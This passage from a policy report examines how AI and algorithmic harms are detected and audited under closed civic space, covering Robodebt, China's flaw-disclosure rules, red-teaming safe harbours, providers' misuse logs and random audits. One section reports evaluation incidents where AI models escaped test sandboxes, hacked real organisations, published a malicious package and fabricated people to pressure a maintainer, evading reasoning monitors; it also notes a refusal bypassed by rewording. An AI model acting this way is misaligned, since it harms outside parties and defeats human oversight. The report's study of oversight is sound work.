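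The full scheme began in July 2016. By January 2017 many people who had received the letters were complaining publicly, and volunteers were collecting their stories under the name #NotMyDebt. That March Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal might have led to a binding decision, but the government did not appeal and carried on with the scheme. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million.

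Critics faced some risk of reprisal in Australia too. In February 2017 the blogger Andie Fox wrote a newspaper article criticising how the welfare agency pursued debts. The department responded by giving details of her case to a columnist, who published them. Others with complaints could reasonably have feared the same treatment.

The table compares how long the harms in all these cases took to become public. The dates are approximate because there were often earlier, less detailed reports.

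| Case | Harm or use began | Detailed public account | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Messenger rumours in Myanmar | September 2017 | April 2018 | 7 months |
| Police app in Xinjiang | November 2017 or earlier | May 2019 | At least 17 months |
| Takaful in Jordan | 2019 | 2023 | About 4 years |
| Geedge in Kazakhstan | About 2019 | September 2025 | About 6 years |
| Geedge in Myanmar | 2023 | September 2025 | About 2 years |
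| AI training in Boko Haram | 2023 | July 2026 | About 3 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2014 | August 2017 | About 3 years |
| Robodebt | July 2016 | January 2017 | About 6 months |

Harms did not always become public sooner in the freer countries. The Dutch families waited about as long for an official public account as the world did for one about AI training in Boko Haram, though the cases are too different to conclude much from the comparison. The visibility of the harm seems to have mattered a great deal. Robodebt's victims received letters stating how much they supposedly owed, while a person tracked by Geedge's software may never learn of it.

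Publicity did not bring quick correction either. Nearly three years passed between the first wave of complaints about Robodebt and the government's retreat. Officials in both countries had received internal legal warnings, but they had reasons to defend the programmes, which promised to save money, and they were judging complaints about their own work.

Freedom to complain made more difference to how the scandals ended. People in the Netherlands and Australia could keep complaining until a court, an ombudsman or a parliament took their side, and both governments eventually had to pay money back. Inquiries then obtained and published internal documents, from which the public learned of the ignored legal advice. In China, a comparable memo about the Xinjiang platform would probably become public only if somebody leaked it.

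### The cases nobody has found

These investigations show that evidence about harmful systems can get out of closed countries, but not how often it does, because a harm that nobody exposed cannot appear on the list. Five cases are known, but the total could be six or 5,000. Large international groups also choose subjects they have the contacts and languages to investigate, so the known cases are probably more alike than the unknown ones.

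The delays in the table are misleading for the same reason. A system introduced in 2023 could appear in a list compiled in December 2026 only if somebody exposed it within four years. If half of such systems take ten years to expose, the list will omit that half, and exposure will seem to take four years at most. Recent systems will therefore tend to look as if they were exposed faster than older ones, even if exposure has not sped up.

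A large leak can partly make up for this, because a company's files list its clients whether or not anyone has complained about them. Researchers could count how many of the foreign deployments in the Geedge documents had already become public in some other way. If two out of five had, the discovery rate for that company's exports would be 40%. The result would apply only to Geedge, and firms that guard their files better may also hide their clients better. The count would also be hard to complete, since Wu lists one of the client countries as still unidentified.

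## Testing AI systems from outside when testers are not free

Most of the investigations described above began after a system had affected people. External red-teaming can find some faults sooner, but testers need several things that governments often deny them where civic space is closed.

A researcher who suspects that a benefits office's chatbot gives wrong advice in a minority language needs access to the chatbot and legal permission to test it, since probing a government website can look like hacking. She has to know the language and the benefit rules to recognise a wrong answer. She must also be free to publish what she finds, and somebody who controls the chatbot must be willing to fix it.

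In a closed country, she could fail at any point. The office may open the chatbot only to registered residents, which ties every question to her name. A prosecutor may treat her questions as an attack. People who work on the minority language may already attract police attention. Publishing her results could be an offence. If the office wants the chatbot to discourage claims, it has no reason to fix the chatbot.

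A tester might still achieve something without publishing, by telling the developer in private. Security researchers have long reported flaws in ordinary software to the company and waited for a fix before publishing the details. Many set a deadline, so a company that does nothing risks exposure. China changed this arrangement in 2021, and its rules are the best-documented case of a state taking control of warnings that outsiders used to issue.

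### China's rules on software flaws

Pwn2Own is an international hacking contest that tells the affected companies about the winning flaws. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Chinese teams won its top title at every competition from 2016 until they stopped taking part. No Chinese team competed in 2018. That year China started its own contest, the Tianfu Cup, whose participants had to report their findings to the government first. Google later said that a flaw from the first Tianfu Cup closely resembled one used in a hacking campaign against Uyghurs.

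Beyond contests, the 2021 rules require a company that learns of a security flaw in its hardware or software to send the details to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, includes a translation of the full rules. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still lists the two-day deadline.

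The rules also limit what researchers may publish:

- They may not reveal a flaw before the company has a fix, unless the authorities agree to publish it early.
- They may not publish details of flaws in the networks, systems and equipment that an operator uses.
- They may not release tools for exploiting a flaw, or deliberately exaggerate its dangers.
- During major national events, they need permission from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, to publish anything about a flaw.
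- They may not give an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the company that provides the product.

Some of this is normal good practice, since publishing a flaw before a fix exists can help criminals. But the rules set no date after which researchers may publish anyway, so a company that never produces a fix can keep the flaw secret indefinitely unless the authorities decide otherwise. The ban on describing flaws in an operator's own systems would probably apply to a police camera network, even after the police had fixed the flaw.

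The law only encourages individuals to report flaws to the government, although Insurance Journal describes it as sending every flaw that Chinese researchers find straight to the ministry. The difference may not matter much in practice. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) points out that when a researcher tells the company about a flaw, the company must then tell the ministry.

The ministry soon showed that it cared about being told of software flaws. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, privately emailed the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j. The foundation maintains this free tool, which programs around the world use to keep records of their activity. By some estimates the flaw affected a tenth of digital systems. By 9 December Chen had followed up with a warning that people were discussing it online. Scott and colleagues consider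 how he handled the disclosure close to best practice.

But the ministry heard about Log4j from someone other than Alibaba Cloud. On 22 December it suspended a partnership with the company for sharing information on cyber threats, and said it would reconsider after six months, according to Euronews' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021). Scott and colleagues could not establish whether the ministry based the suspension on the new rules or on its contract with the company. The suspension was a fairly mild penalty, but other companies could see that telling the people able to fix a flaw was not enough to avoid one.

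Governments have good reasons to want early warning of software flaws. A ministry that had known about the Log4j flaw in November could have started protecting hospitals and power stations two weeks before it became widely known. China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that the rules aim to prevent leaks and "explicitly support" giving information directly to foreign companies, which matches the text of the rules.

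In China, a person who reports a flaw to get it fixed may be helping the state to exploit it. Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and the national cyber emergency centre. The centre's partners include a contractor for the armed forces and an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own hacking, but researchers in the United States don't have to hand over what they find.

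### Whether the reports dried up

If the rules frightened researchers, foreign software companies should have received fewer reports from China. Scott and colleagues looked for this drop in about 24,000 entries in security notices from Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5, which often credit the person or company that found a flaw. They checked for changes around July 2020, when a draft law first mentioned the reporting duty; July 2021, when the rules were published; and September 2021, when they took effect.

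They found little sign that the rules had an effect. Apple's and VMware's credits to Chinese organisations showed no significant change, and F5 had never credited a Chinese company. Red Hat's credits to Chinese organisations dropped sharply in April 2017, but that was long before the rules.

Only Microsoft's figures seemed to fit. Its credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. Over roughly the next year and a half they averaged about 11 a month, 61% below the 27 that earlier trends suggested.

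Even this fall, the largest recent one in the data, probably owed more to an American trade restriction than to the Chinese rules. Qihoo 360 had earned 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020, and it earned only 11 afterwards. On 5 June 2020, the US Commerce Department had added the company to a list of foreign companies subject to trade restrictions. Entries that credited nobody, or nobody from an identifiable country, rose by a similar amount for about five months, so Microsoft may have been working through Qihoo's earlier reports without naming the company. However, the Microsoft figures cover only about six months after the Chinese rules took effect, which may be too short a period to show a slower decline.

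China's own public records changed much more. The national cyber emergency centre runs a database that includes flaws in industrial control systems, the equipment that operates factories and power plants. Cary and Del Rosso report that it published a few hundred such flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. They suspect that the ministry was not passing reports on to the manufacturers, because if the database had only been waiting for fixes, the entries should have appeared as manufacturers released them. One foreign manufacturer told them it was receiving far fewer reports from China than before, though this is a single anonymous account.

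These findings can all be true. Chinese researchers may have kept reporting flaws to Apple while the Chinese public learned much less about flaws in industrial equipment. The government almost certainly learned more than before. This counts against the strong form of the claim about closed civic space, because in this case a closed state increased its own supply of information. But it removed outsiders' ability to go public if the state or the company did nothing.

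One of the ministry's databases now accepts reports about AI products, according to the South China Morning Post. In December 2025 a state research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), launched a separate collection of AI security flaws under the ministry's guidance, according to the investment site Webull. A researcher who finds a security flaw in a Chinese chatbot would therefore probably come under the 2021 rules. It is less clear whether a biased or false answer counts as a security flaw. If it doesn't, these rules would neither stop the researcher from publishing it nor require the company to receive her report.

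Some testing inside China becomes public. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how researchers at Peking University found a flaw that could make DeepSeek's R1 model produce endless output. CAICT and the company Ant Group also found that 6% of R1's reasoning involved "sensitive categories", and called this a new kind of content risk. If "sensitive" includes politics, as it often does in Chinese rules on content, official testers may record an answer as a fault when a user would consider it honest. Even a country with many capable testers can leave some faults unexamined because nobody is allowed to call them faults.

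### Safe harbours and flaw reports

AI companies also discourage testers, including in open countries. Their terms of service often forbid what a tester has to do, such as getting a model to produce hate speech. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work.

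Longpre and colleagues also report that some researchers chose milder tests than they thought useful, or shared their results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who do such work. It leaves out anyone who decided not to start, so it may understate the problem.

The proposed remedy is two promises from AI companies, known as safe harbours. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Researchers must report promptly, avoid harming users or taking their data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company must not be the sole judge of good faith, which Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

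In a technical safe harbour, an AI company promises not to suspend the accounts of outside researchers who test its systems. The company cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits vouch for people in advance. Alternatively, the company could offer a transparent appeal to anyone it suspends.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group of researchers developed the idea further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed standard forms for reporting flaws in AI, a programme at each company to receive them, and a way to pass reports to other companies whose models might share the flaw. Sharing reports matters because a method that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on others, and a tester who writes to one company has no easy way to warn the rest.

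Companies have adopted some of this. OpenAI extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat ambiguous. The wider industry was far behind. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting a flaw and only 48 (18%) had a policy that mentioned AI flaws.

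The policies also cover some kinds of flaw more often than others. Companies usually accept reports that somebody could copy their model (90%) or hijack it with hidden instructions (71%), but are much less likely to accept reports of harmful output (45%), ways to talk a model out of its restrictions (27%) or false answers (17%). Yet Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that most concerned harmful content. A company may therefore reject a report that its model wrongly advised a benefit claimant, while accepting one about a threat to its intellectual property.

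Safe harbours would help less in a closed country, because a company's promise does not bind a prosecutor. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal covers only civil claims. They ask governments to protect testers from criminal charges, but a government that prosecutes critics is unlikely to agree. Vouching would also cause difficulties, because universities in closed countries often answer to the state, and a researcher might have to tell officials what she planned to test before she began. A foreign university could vouch for her instead, but the connection might look suspicious.

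### Local testers and the models they can reach

Some researchers cannot open an account. OpenAI has not offered ChatGPT in China or Russia, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers in China from connecting their software to its models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate, citing national security. OpenAI and Anthropic have to obey sanctions and have reason to fear that a hostile government might misuse their models. But the limits also exclude independent researchers, who may disagree with that government.

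A researcher in Beijing could disguise her location, but that would break the company's terms and perhaps Chinese law. Breaking the terms could lose her the protection of a safe harbour. Qihoo's disappearance from Microsoft's credits suggests how much testing such restrictions can prevent, although Qihoo was a large company with close ties to the Chinese government. Scott and colleagues give another example. In 2019, sanctions led GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to block developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea.

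Losing local testers matters most for languages and customs that developers know little about. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that models' safeguards can be weaker in less common languages. Emigrants can do some of this testing from abroad, but someone who left ten years ago may not know new slang or recent changes to benefit rules.

Singapore's government tried to fill this gap in late 2024. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority and the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming challenge for more than 350 people from Singapore, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Some were specialists in culture and language who met in Singapore, but most took part online. Participants tested four models, Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION, in English and in regional languages.

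The participants looked for cultural bias, and the models gave them many stereotyped answers about gender, ethnicity, religion and region, even to fairly ordinary questions. Recognising such an answer can take local knowledge, because an insult to people from one Indonesian province may look harmless to an engineer in California. The testers were trying to provoke these answers, so the results do not measure how often ordinary users would see them.

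Chinese and Vietnamese people took part in the exercise, which shows that people from closed countries can do some outside testing. But the organisers had picked a fairly safe subject. A Vietnamese participant who catches an American or Singaporean model stereotyping rural women does not embarrass the Vietnamese government. The exercise offers no evidence that the same person could safely test a Vietnamese police system or publish a model's false statements about the Communist Party.

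### What people abroad can test

Testers in free countries can do some of the work that local testers cannot. How much they can do depends on where the system runs.

| System | Can somebody abroad test it? | What they would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable model | Yes, on their own computers | How an organisation has changed the model and what it uses it for |
| Public chatbot or other online service | Usually, if it accepts foreign users | Whether local users get different answers |
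| Phone app | Partly, if they can get a copy | What happens on the operator's servers |
| System inside a police station or benefits office | Rarely, without a leak or the operator's help | Its settings, its data and what officials do with the results |

Downloadable models are the easiest to test because nobody can suspend the tester's account. Longpre and colleagues cite this as one reason so much red-teaming in 2024 used Meta's Llama models. Chinese companies now release many of the strongest downloadable models, so a researcher in Nairobi or Berlin can examine a leading Chinese model more thoroughly than a leading American one that runs only on its developer's servers. The US government testing body CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Beijing company Z.ai.

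Testers abroad can also examine online services. Taiwan's National Security Bureau inspected five Chinese AI tools, including DeepSeek and Doubao, and reported security risks and biased content, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Taiwan's government has an interest in discouraging the use of Chinese products, but independent researchers can check such findings by putting similar questions to the same services, as long as the companies still accept foreign users and have not changed the models since.

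A system inside a police station is much harder to judge, even when its model is public. Suppose researchers abroad obtain a face-recognition model and find that it mistakes one person for another once in every million comparisons. Suppose also that a city's cameras compare 50,000 people a day with a watch list. If the list has 100 names, the cameras make 5 million comparisons and produce about five false matches a day. If it has 10,000 names, they produce about 500.

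Researchers abroad can measure a face recognition model's error rate correctly and still not know whether it produces five false matches in a city or 500. The police could also have set the software to accept weaker matches, which would raise the error rate. And five false matches could do more harm than 500 if officers arrest everyone the software flags instead of checking the pictures first. The police hold the watch list, the settings and the arrest records, so a tester abroad could show that the software can mistake an innocent man for a suspect, but not how many times it has done so or what happened to the men.

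## Monitoring that needs no complainant

Someone with access to the police's records could count the false matches and arrests without waiting for any of the men to complain. That makes police-patrol oversight attractive where complaining is dangerous, and several kinds already exist for AI. Companies search their own usage data for misuse. Developers and government institutes test models, and China's internet regulator vets many services before their release. China's experience with air pollution also shows that automatic measurement can stop local officials from falsifying figures.

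### What AI companies see in their own logs

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can record what each user types, what the model answers, and details such as the phone number or internet address behind an account. Automated checks flag suspicious accounts. Investigators then read those accounts' conversations and look for traces of the same activity elsewhere on the internet. Victims don't have to complain, or even know that anyone is targeting them.

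Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic believes one group of accounts belonged to people connected with Chinese police and state security offices. A city's cyber police unit used Claude to follow online opinion, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A police academy student had the model name ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning, summoning them for a coercive talk or watching their movements. According to Anthropic, the users in each case were identifying people likely to file official grievances so the authorities could intercept them first.

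This evidence about China's state-run complaint channels could hardly have come from the channels themselves, since officials wanted to stop these people before they reached a petition office. It also suggests that complaints are missing from those channels partly because officials prevent them, as well as because people are afraid to complain.

In Iran, Anthropic found 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. The other built a browser extension that secretly collected the identities of social media users. The extension looked like a tool for prayer times, so people who installed it would have had no reason to complain.

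OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how much a single account can reveal. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI searched for a hashtag mentioned in the status report and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, where hardly anyone had engaged with the posts.

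The same user described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics. These figures may be inflated, because they come from reports the user was editing, perhaps for superiors who wanted to hear of success. OpenAI matched some of the claims to public evidence. One concerned a false announcement of the dissident Jie Lijian's death, with pictures of a gravestone, which spread online in August 2023.

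The operators also said they had turned X's complaint system against a dissident, Hui Bo, by provoking him into arguments and then filing thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI could not confirm that they sent the reports, but X had restricted his account by late November 2025. A platform that counted those reports as independent complaints would have misjudged him.

### What the logs miss, and whom they can expose

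Banning an account does not necessarily stop a surveillance system. In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. At the consultant's request, the software could write a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. The finished platform uses AI models on local machines. Anthropic banned the consultant, which interrupted the design work but left the platform running, and the company has no logs of how the intelligence service uses it.

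OpenAI found that the Chinese operation also ran DeepSeek and Qwen models locally. Models that anyone can download are easier for outsiders to test, but they also let a security agency work where no provider can see it. Officials who read these threat reports therefore have a reason to switch to downloadable models.

Detection can also come late. Claude refused to write one weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user reworded the request and got usable guidance. Another of the Chinese accounts met no resistance over many sessions. In Iran, Claude refused openly political profiling but helped with much of the surveillance software, perhaps because a request to fix code looks much the same whoever makes it.

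Nobody can work out a rate of misuse from these reports, because the companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable rather than typical. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, which may well be true of the number of security agencies using commercial chatbots. The companies also decide whom to tell. Anthropic shares information with other companies and, where it thinks appropriate, with authorities, but the ten Chinese citizens needed protection from their own authorities.

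The logs expose a government's opponents as easily as they expose its police. Anthropic's report links one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition group, and says at least four of the people involved worked for the media outlets of the MEK's political wing. It also names the district in Bangladesh where one man produced fake news in favour of the Awami League, a party that has lost power. Both operations involved serious deception. The MEK-linked group impersonated an activist and built profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest records, so Anthropic had good reason to act.

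Still, a company that can find a propagandist can find a peaceful critic by the same means. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so an honest journalist in Tehran would need the same disguised connection and foreign phone number that the state's propagandists used. The risk to critics then depends largely on who can demand the logs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that China's rules require providers to keep logs for the authorities. Under such rules, the technology used to detect misuse can also be used to find dissidents.

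### Failures that testers found before the victims did

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had been able to reach two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

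The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

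An overseer waiting for complaints would have learned nothing from the two organisations that had not noticed, even if they were free to speak. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company came across in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, first scanning them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

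By September, Anthropic (2026) had also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. After closer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had acted recklessly. METR's investigators will have access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic found a case it had missed while preparing for them, which is a good argument for letting outsiders check a company's own monitoring.

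Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found they would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated. This failure is a reason for some caution about the larger search too, since it relied on Claude to judge Claude's transcripts.

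The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar experience. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In ten runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

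On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within about an hour. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and nobody was watching the test as it ran. The maintainer's refusal had protected the project, but AISI investigated because of an alert from its own monitoring.

The tests caused all these incidents. The testers had removed safeguards that apply to ordinary users, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often released models behave this way. But they show that people who keep complete records can find serious failures without a complainant, at least when the failures leave traces in those records. Wrong advice from a benefits chatbot may leave no such trace, because the conversation can look normal to anyone who does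 not know the rules.

Testing also has to keep up with the models. AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs have risen and that some testers say they now get far less time with a model before its release.

A closed country could set up an institute like AISI and find many of the same faults in private companies' models. Its ministers would see the results and might act on them. But AISI also published an account of its own mistakes, including its failure to reconsider open internet access as models improved. An institute whose staff could lose their jobs or their freedom for embarrassing the government would be less likely to publish such an account, and even less likely to ask to examine the police's camera system.

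### China's filings and inspections

Since March 2022, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has required platforms to file details of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to update the filing when the system changes. Providers of generative AI with the same capacity must also complete a security assessment before they offer a service to the public.

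The provider does the testing and submits a report, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, an entry on the Chinese standard in AGORA, a collection of AI rules. Officials then review the report. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) explains that a newer national standard, GB/T 45654–2025, now sets the security requirements. According to a guide for companies by Tech Jacks Solutions, the provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, 500 prompts that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer.

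Some of this protects ordinary people. CSET, which translated the earlier standard, notes that the risks listed there include biased algorithms and leaks of personal information. They also include wrong answers about China's political system and history. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) finds that the algorithm register's templates for recommendation systems concentrate on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, while those for generative AI stress national security, misinformation and harmful output.

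The system is also large. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists another 72 for March and April 2026. The regulator may take down services that have not filed, according to Chambers, and it now requires security assessments of AI companions that reach a million registered users. It also checks companies after they release their services. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the regulator announced an investigation of AI applications for data security problems and harmful content, and that the first results, in July, involved Huawei, Alibaba,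 Zhipu and DeepSeek.

This is a more extensive patrol than most open countries have, and it probably catches many product faults. Its priorities show in the filing rule, which applies to services that might influence opinion or help people to organise. That is a poor measure of how badly a service could hurt someone. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) also notes that the generative AI rules cover services offered to the public but not internal use. The rules would therefore not cover a model that police officers use only among themselves, even if its mistakes sent people to prison.

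The political test can work against people the state has harmed. If the authorities regard the misuse of health codes in Henan as sensitive, a provider may have to train its chatbot not to describe it. The inspection would then remove information that might have helped victims understand what had happened to them.

Victims get little from the results either. Only the CAC, not the public, receives the full technical details. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the Chinese duties serve the state's control of content and that individuals have little recourse. The regulator could use the same system to measure other things, such as how often a police camera leads to a wrongful arrest, but it has no reason to do so.

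Local officials may also supply bad numbers, and Anastasopoulos and Lian add that companies selling surveillance software may overstate its reliability. An inspector who reads only the paperwork could miss both problems.

### Automatic pollution monitors

China had the same problem with air pollution and partly solved it. Local environmental offices used to collect readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. Officials could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number, and they had a reason to, because air quality counted towards their promotion.

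From late 2012 the government connected monitoring stations to a national network that sent readings to Beijing in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, at 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city's switch. Reported levels rose at once by 35% of their later average and stayed higher, which suggests that earlier figures had been falsified.

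A working paper version, *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020), reports that PM10 readings rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre after the switch, to an average of 99.5. The old figures had therefore left out roughly a third of the pollution. The rise was about 54% of the old level, which was about 64.5.

Falsification is the most likely explanation for the jump. The stations kept the same PM10 equipment and method, so new instruments cannot account for it. Satellite measurements of haze showed no sudden change on the dates when cities switched, so the air had probably not become dirtier.

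Reported pollution rose in more than 70% of the cities that the researchers could assess separately, and the increase was statistically significant in 33, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). Underreporting varied greatly and was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, so Beijing could not have corrected the old figures by adding a fixed percentage.

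The new network made cheating harder. Readings left the city before anyone could edit them, and an alert went off if a station's readings didn't match those from nearby stations. The public could see hourly figures on official websites and phone apps. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the switch, though the government was also publicising the dangers of pollution at the time.

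Sensors also have weaknesses. Chinese media have described officials spraying water in front of a monitor, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examines monitors that their operators strategically shut down. Even good data may not lead to action. In Buntaine and colleagues' experiment, regulators had the factories' emissions figures but often acted only when complaints prompted them.

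This patrol began partly outside the state. In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing started publishing hourly readings of finer particles on Twitter, which were typically higher than the official statistics suggested. Greenstone and colleagues credit these readings with raising public doubts, which the government later tried to answer with better monitoring. As with the Firestone tires, someone outside the responsible agency exposed a gap that routine monitoring later filled.

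### What an equivalent for AI could measure

The pollution network worked because a machine took the reading, the result went straight to a higher office, and other stations provided a check. An AI system can also record its decisions automatically. A useful log would include the information the system used, its answer, the software version and any change an official made by hand.

Engineers can make such a log hard to alter by giving every entry a short code, calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Changing an old entry then changes every code after it. If an outside office receives the latest code each hour, officials cannot quietly rewrite last month's decisions. In Henan, a central auditor could have used a log like this to see who turned the depositors' health codes red.

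The log proves only that nobody altered the record later. Officials could still enter false information or make a decision outside the system. Inspectors can compare a pollution monitor's reading with a legal limit, but to find out whether a refusal of benefits recorded in the log was right, somebody has to investigate the case again.

Random audits would do this for a sample. If a share e of all decisions is wrong, the chance that an audit of n decisions finds no errors is

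(1 − e)^n

If a welfare algorithm gets 5% of its decisions wrong, an auditor who reinvestigates 200 of them should find about ten mistakes, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 25,000. Rarer errors require larger samples. If only one decision in 1,000 is wrong, an audit of 200 has about an 82% chance of finding no mistakes, and the auditor needs nearly 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

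Police systems may need much smaller audits. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with the ten. An auditor who checked 50 of the flagged people would have about a 95% chance of finding that all 50 were innocent. Even such a small check would show that a flag alone is a very poor reason to arrest anyone.

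Unlike complaints, audits also cover mistakes in people's favour and harm that the people affected never learn about. This makes audits useful in free countries too.

The office under review must not choose the sample, or it will hand over its best files. The auditor should draw cases from the protected log and be free to talk to the people concerned. Those people must also feel safe enough to answer truthfully. Commercial auditors struggled to get truthful answers in Xinjiang's factories because workers did not feel safe. An auditor who checks only whether officials followed the rules will miss an unfair rule. Jordan's cash aid system could have passed such an audit while still leaving foreign husbands and children out of a household.

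### Which patrol suits which harm

The table compares the patrols by the harms they can catch. The last column is a judgement about what protected logs and audits could do, based on the pollution monitors and the arithmetic above.

| Harm | Provider logs | Tests by developers and institutes | China's filing and inspection | Protected logs and random audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product faults | Some, if the company searches for them | Often, if testers think of the fault | Often, in public services | Often |
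| Discrimination in services | Rarely | Partly, but testers need realistic cases | Partly, since the standards cover bias | Often, if auditors can compare groups |
| Misuse by private actors | Often, on the provider's own servers | Only whether misuse is possible | Partly, mainly harmful content | Rarely |
| Abuse by the state | Sometimes, if officials use a foreign provider | Rarely | Rarely, and it may hide the abuse | Only if a higher office wants to know |

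A closed country could gain most from a new patrol that looks for discrimination. Even a leadership that cares nothing for free speech could find such an audit useful, because central ministries often want to know whether local offices are paying the right people. A local office cannot easily filter the audit's findings the way the prefecture's propaganda department filtered complaints.

Abuse by the state is harder to detect because domestic monitors report to the state. A central auditor might expose a local police chief who used cameras to settle private scores. If national leaders had ordered the surveillance, the auditor's job would probably be to make sure the cameras worked. Some abuses of this kind showed up in American companies' logs in 2026, but only because Chinese, Iranian and Malian users had chosen an American product.

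## Rules and complaint channels operated from abroad

When a government is responsible for a harm, it helps to have an overseer in another country. Since 1994, development banks have taken complaints from people affected by their projects. The United States has presumed since 2022 that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer shows otherwise. Each arrangement removes a different obstacle that complainants face in countries with closed civic space, though neither was designed for AI.

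### Complaining to a foreign lender

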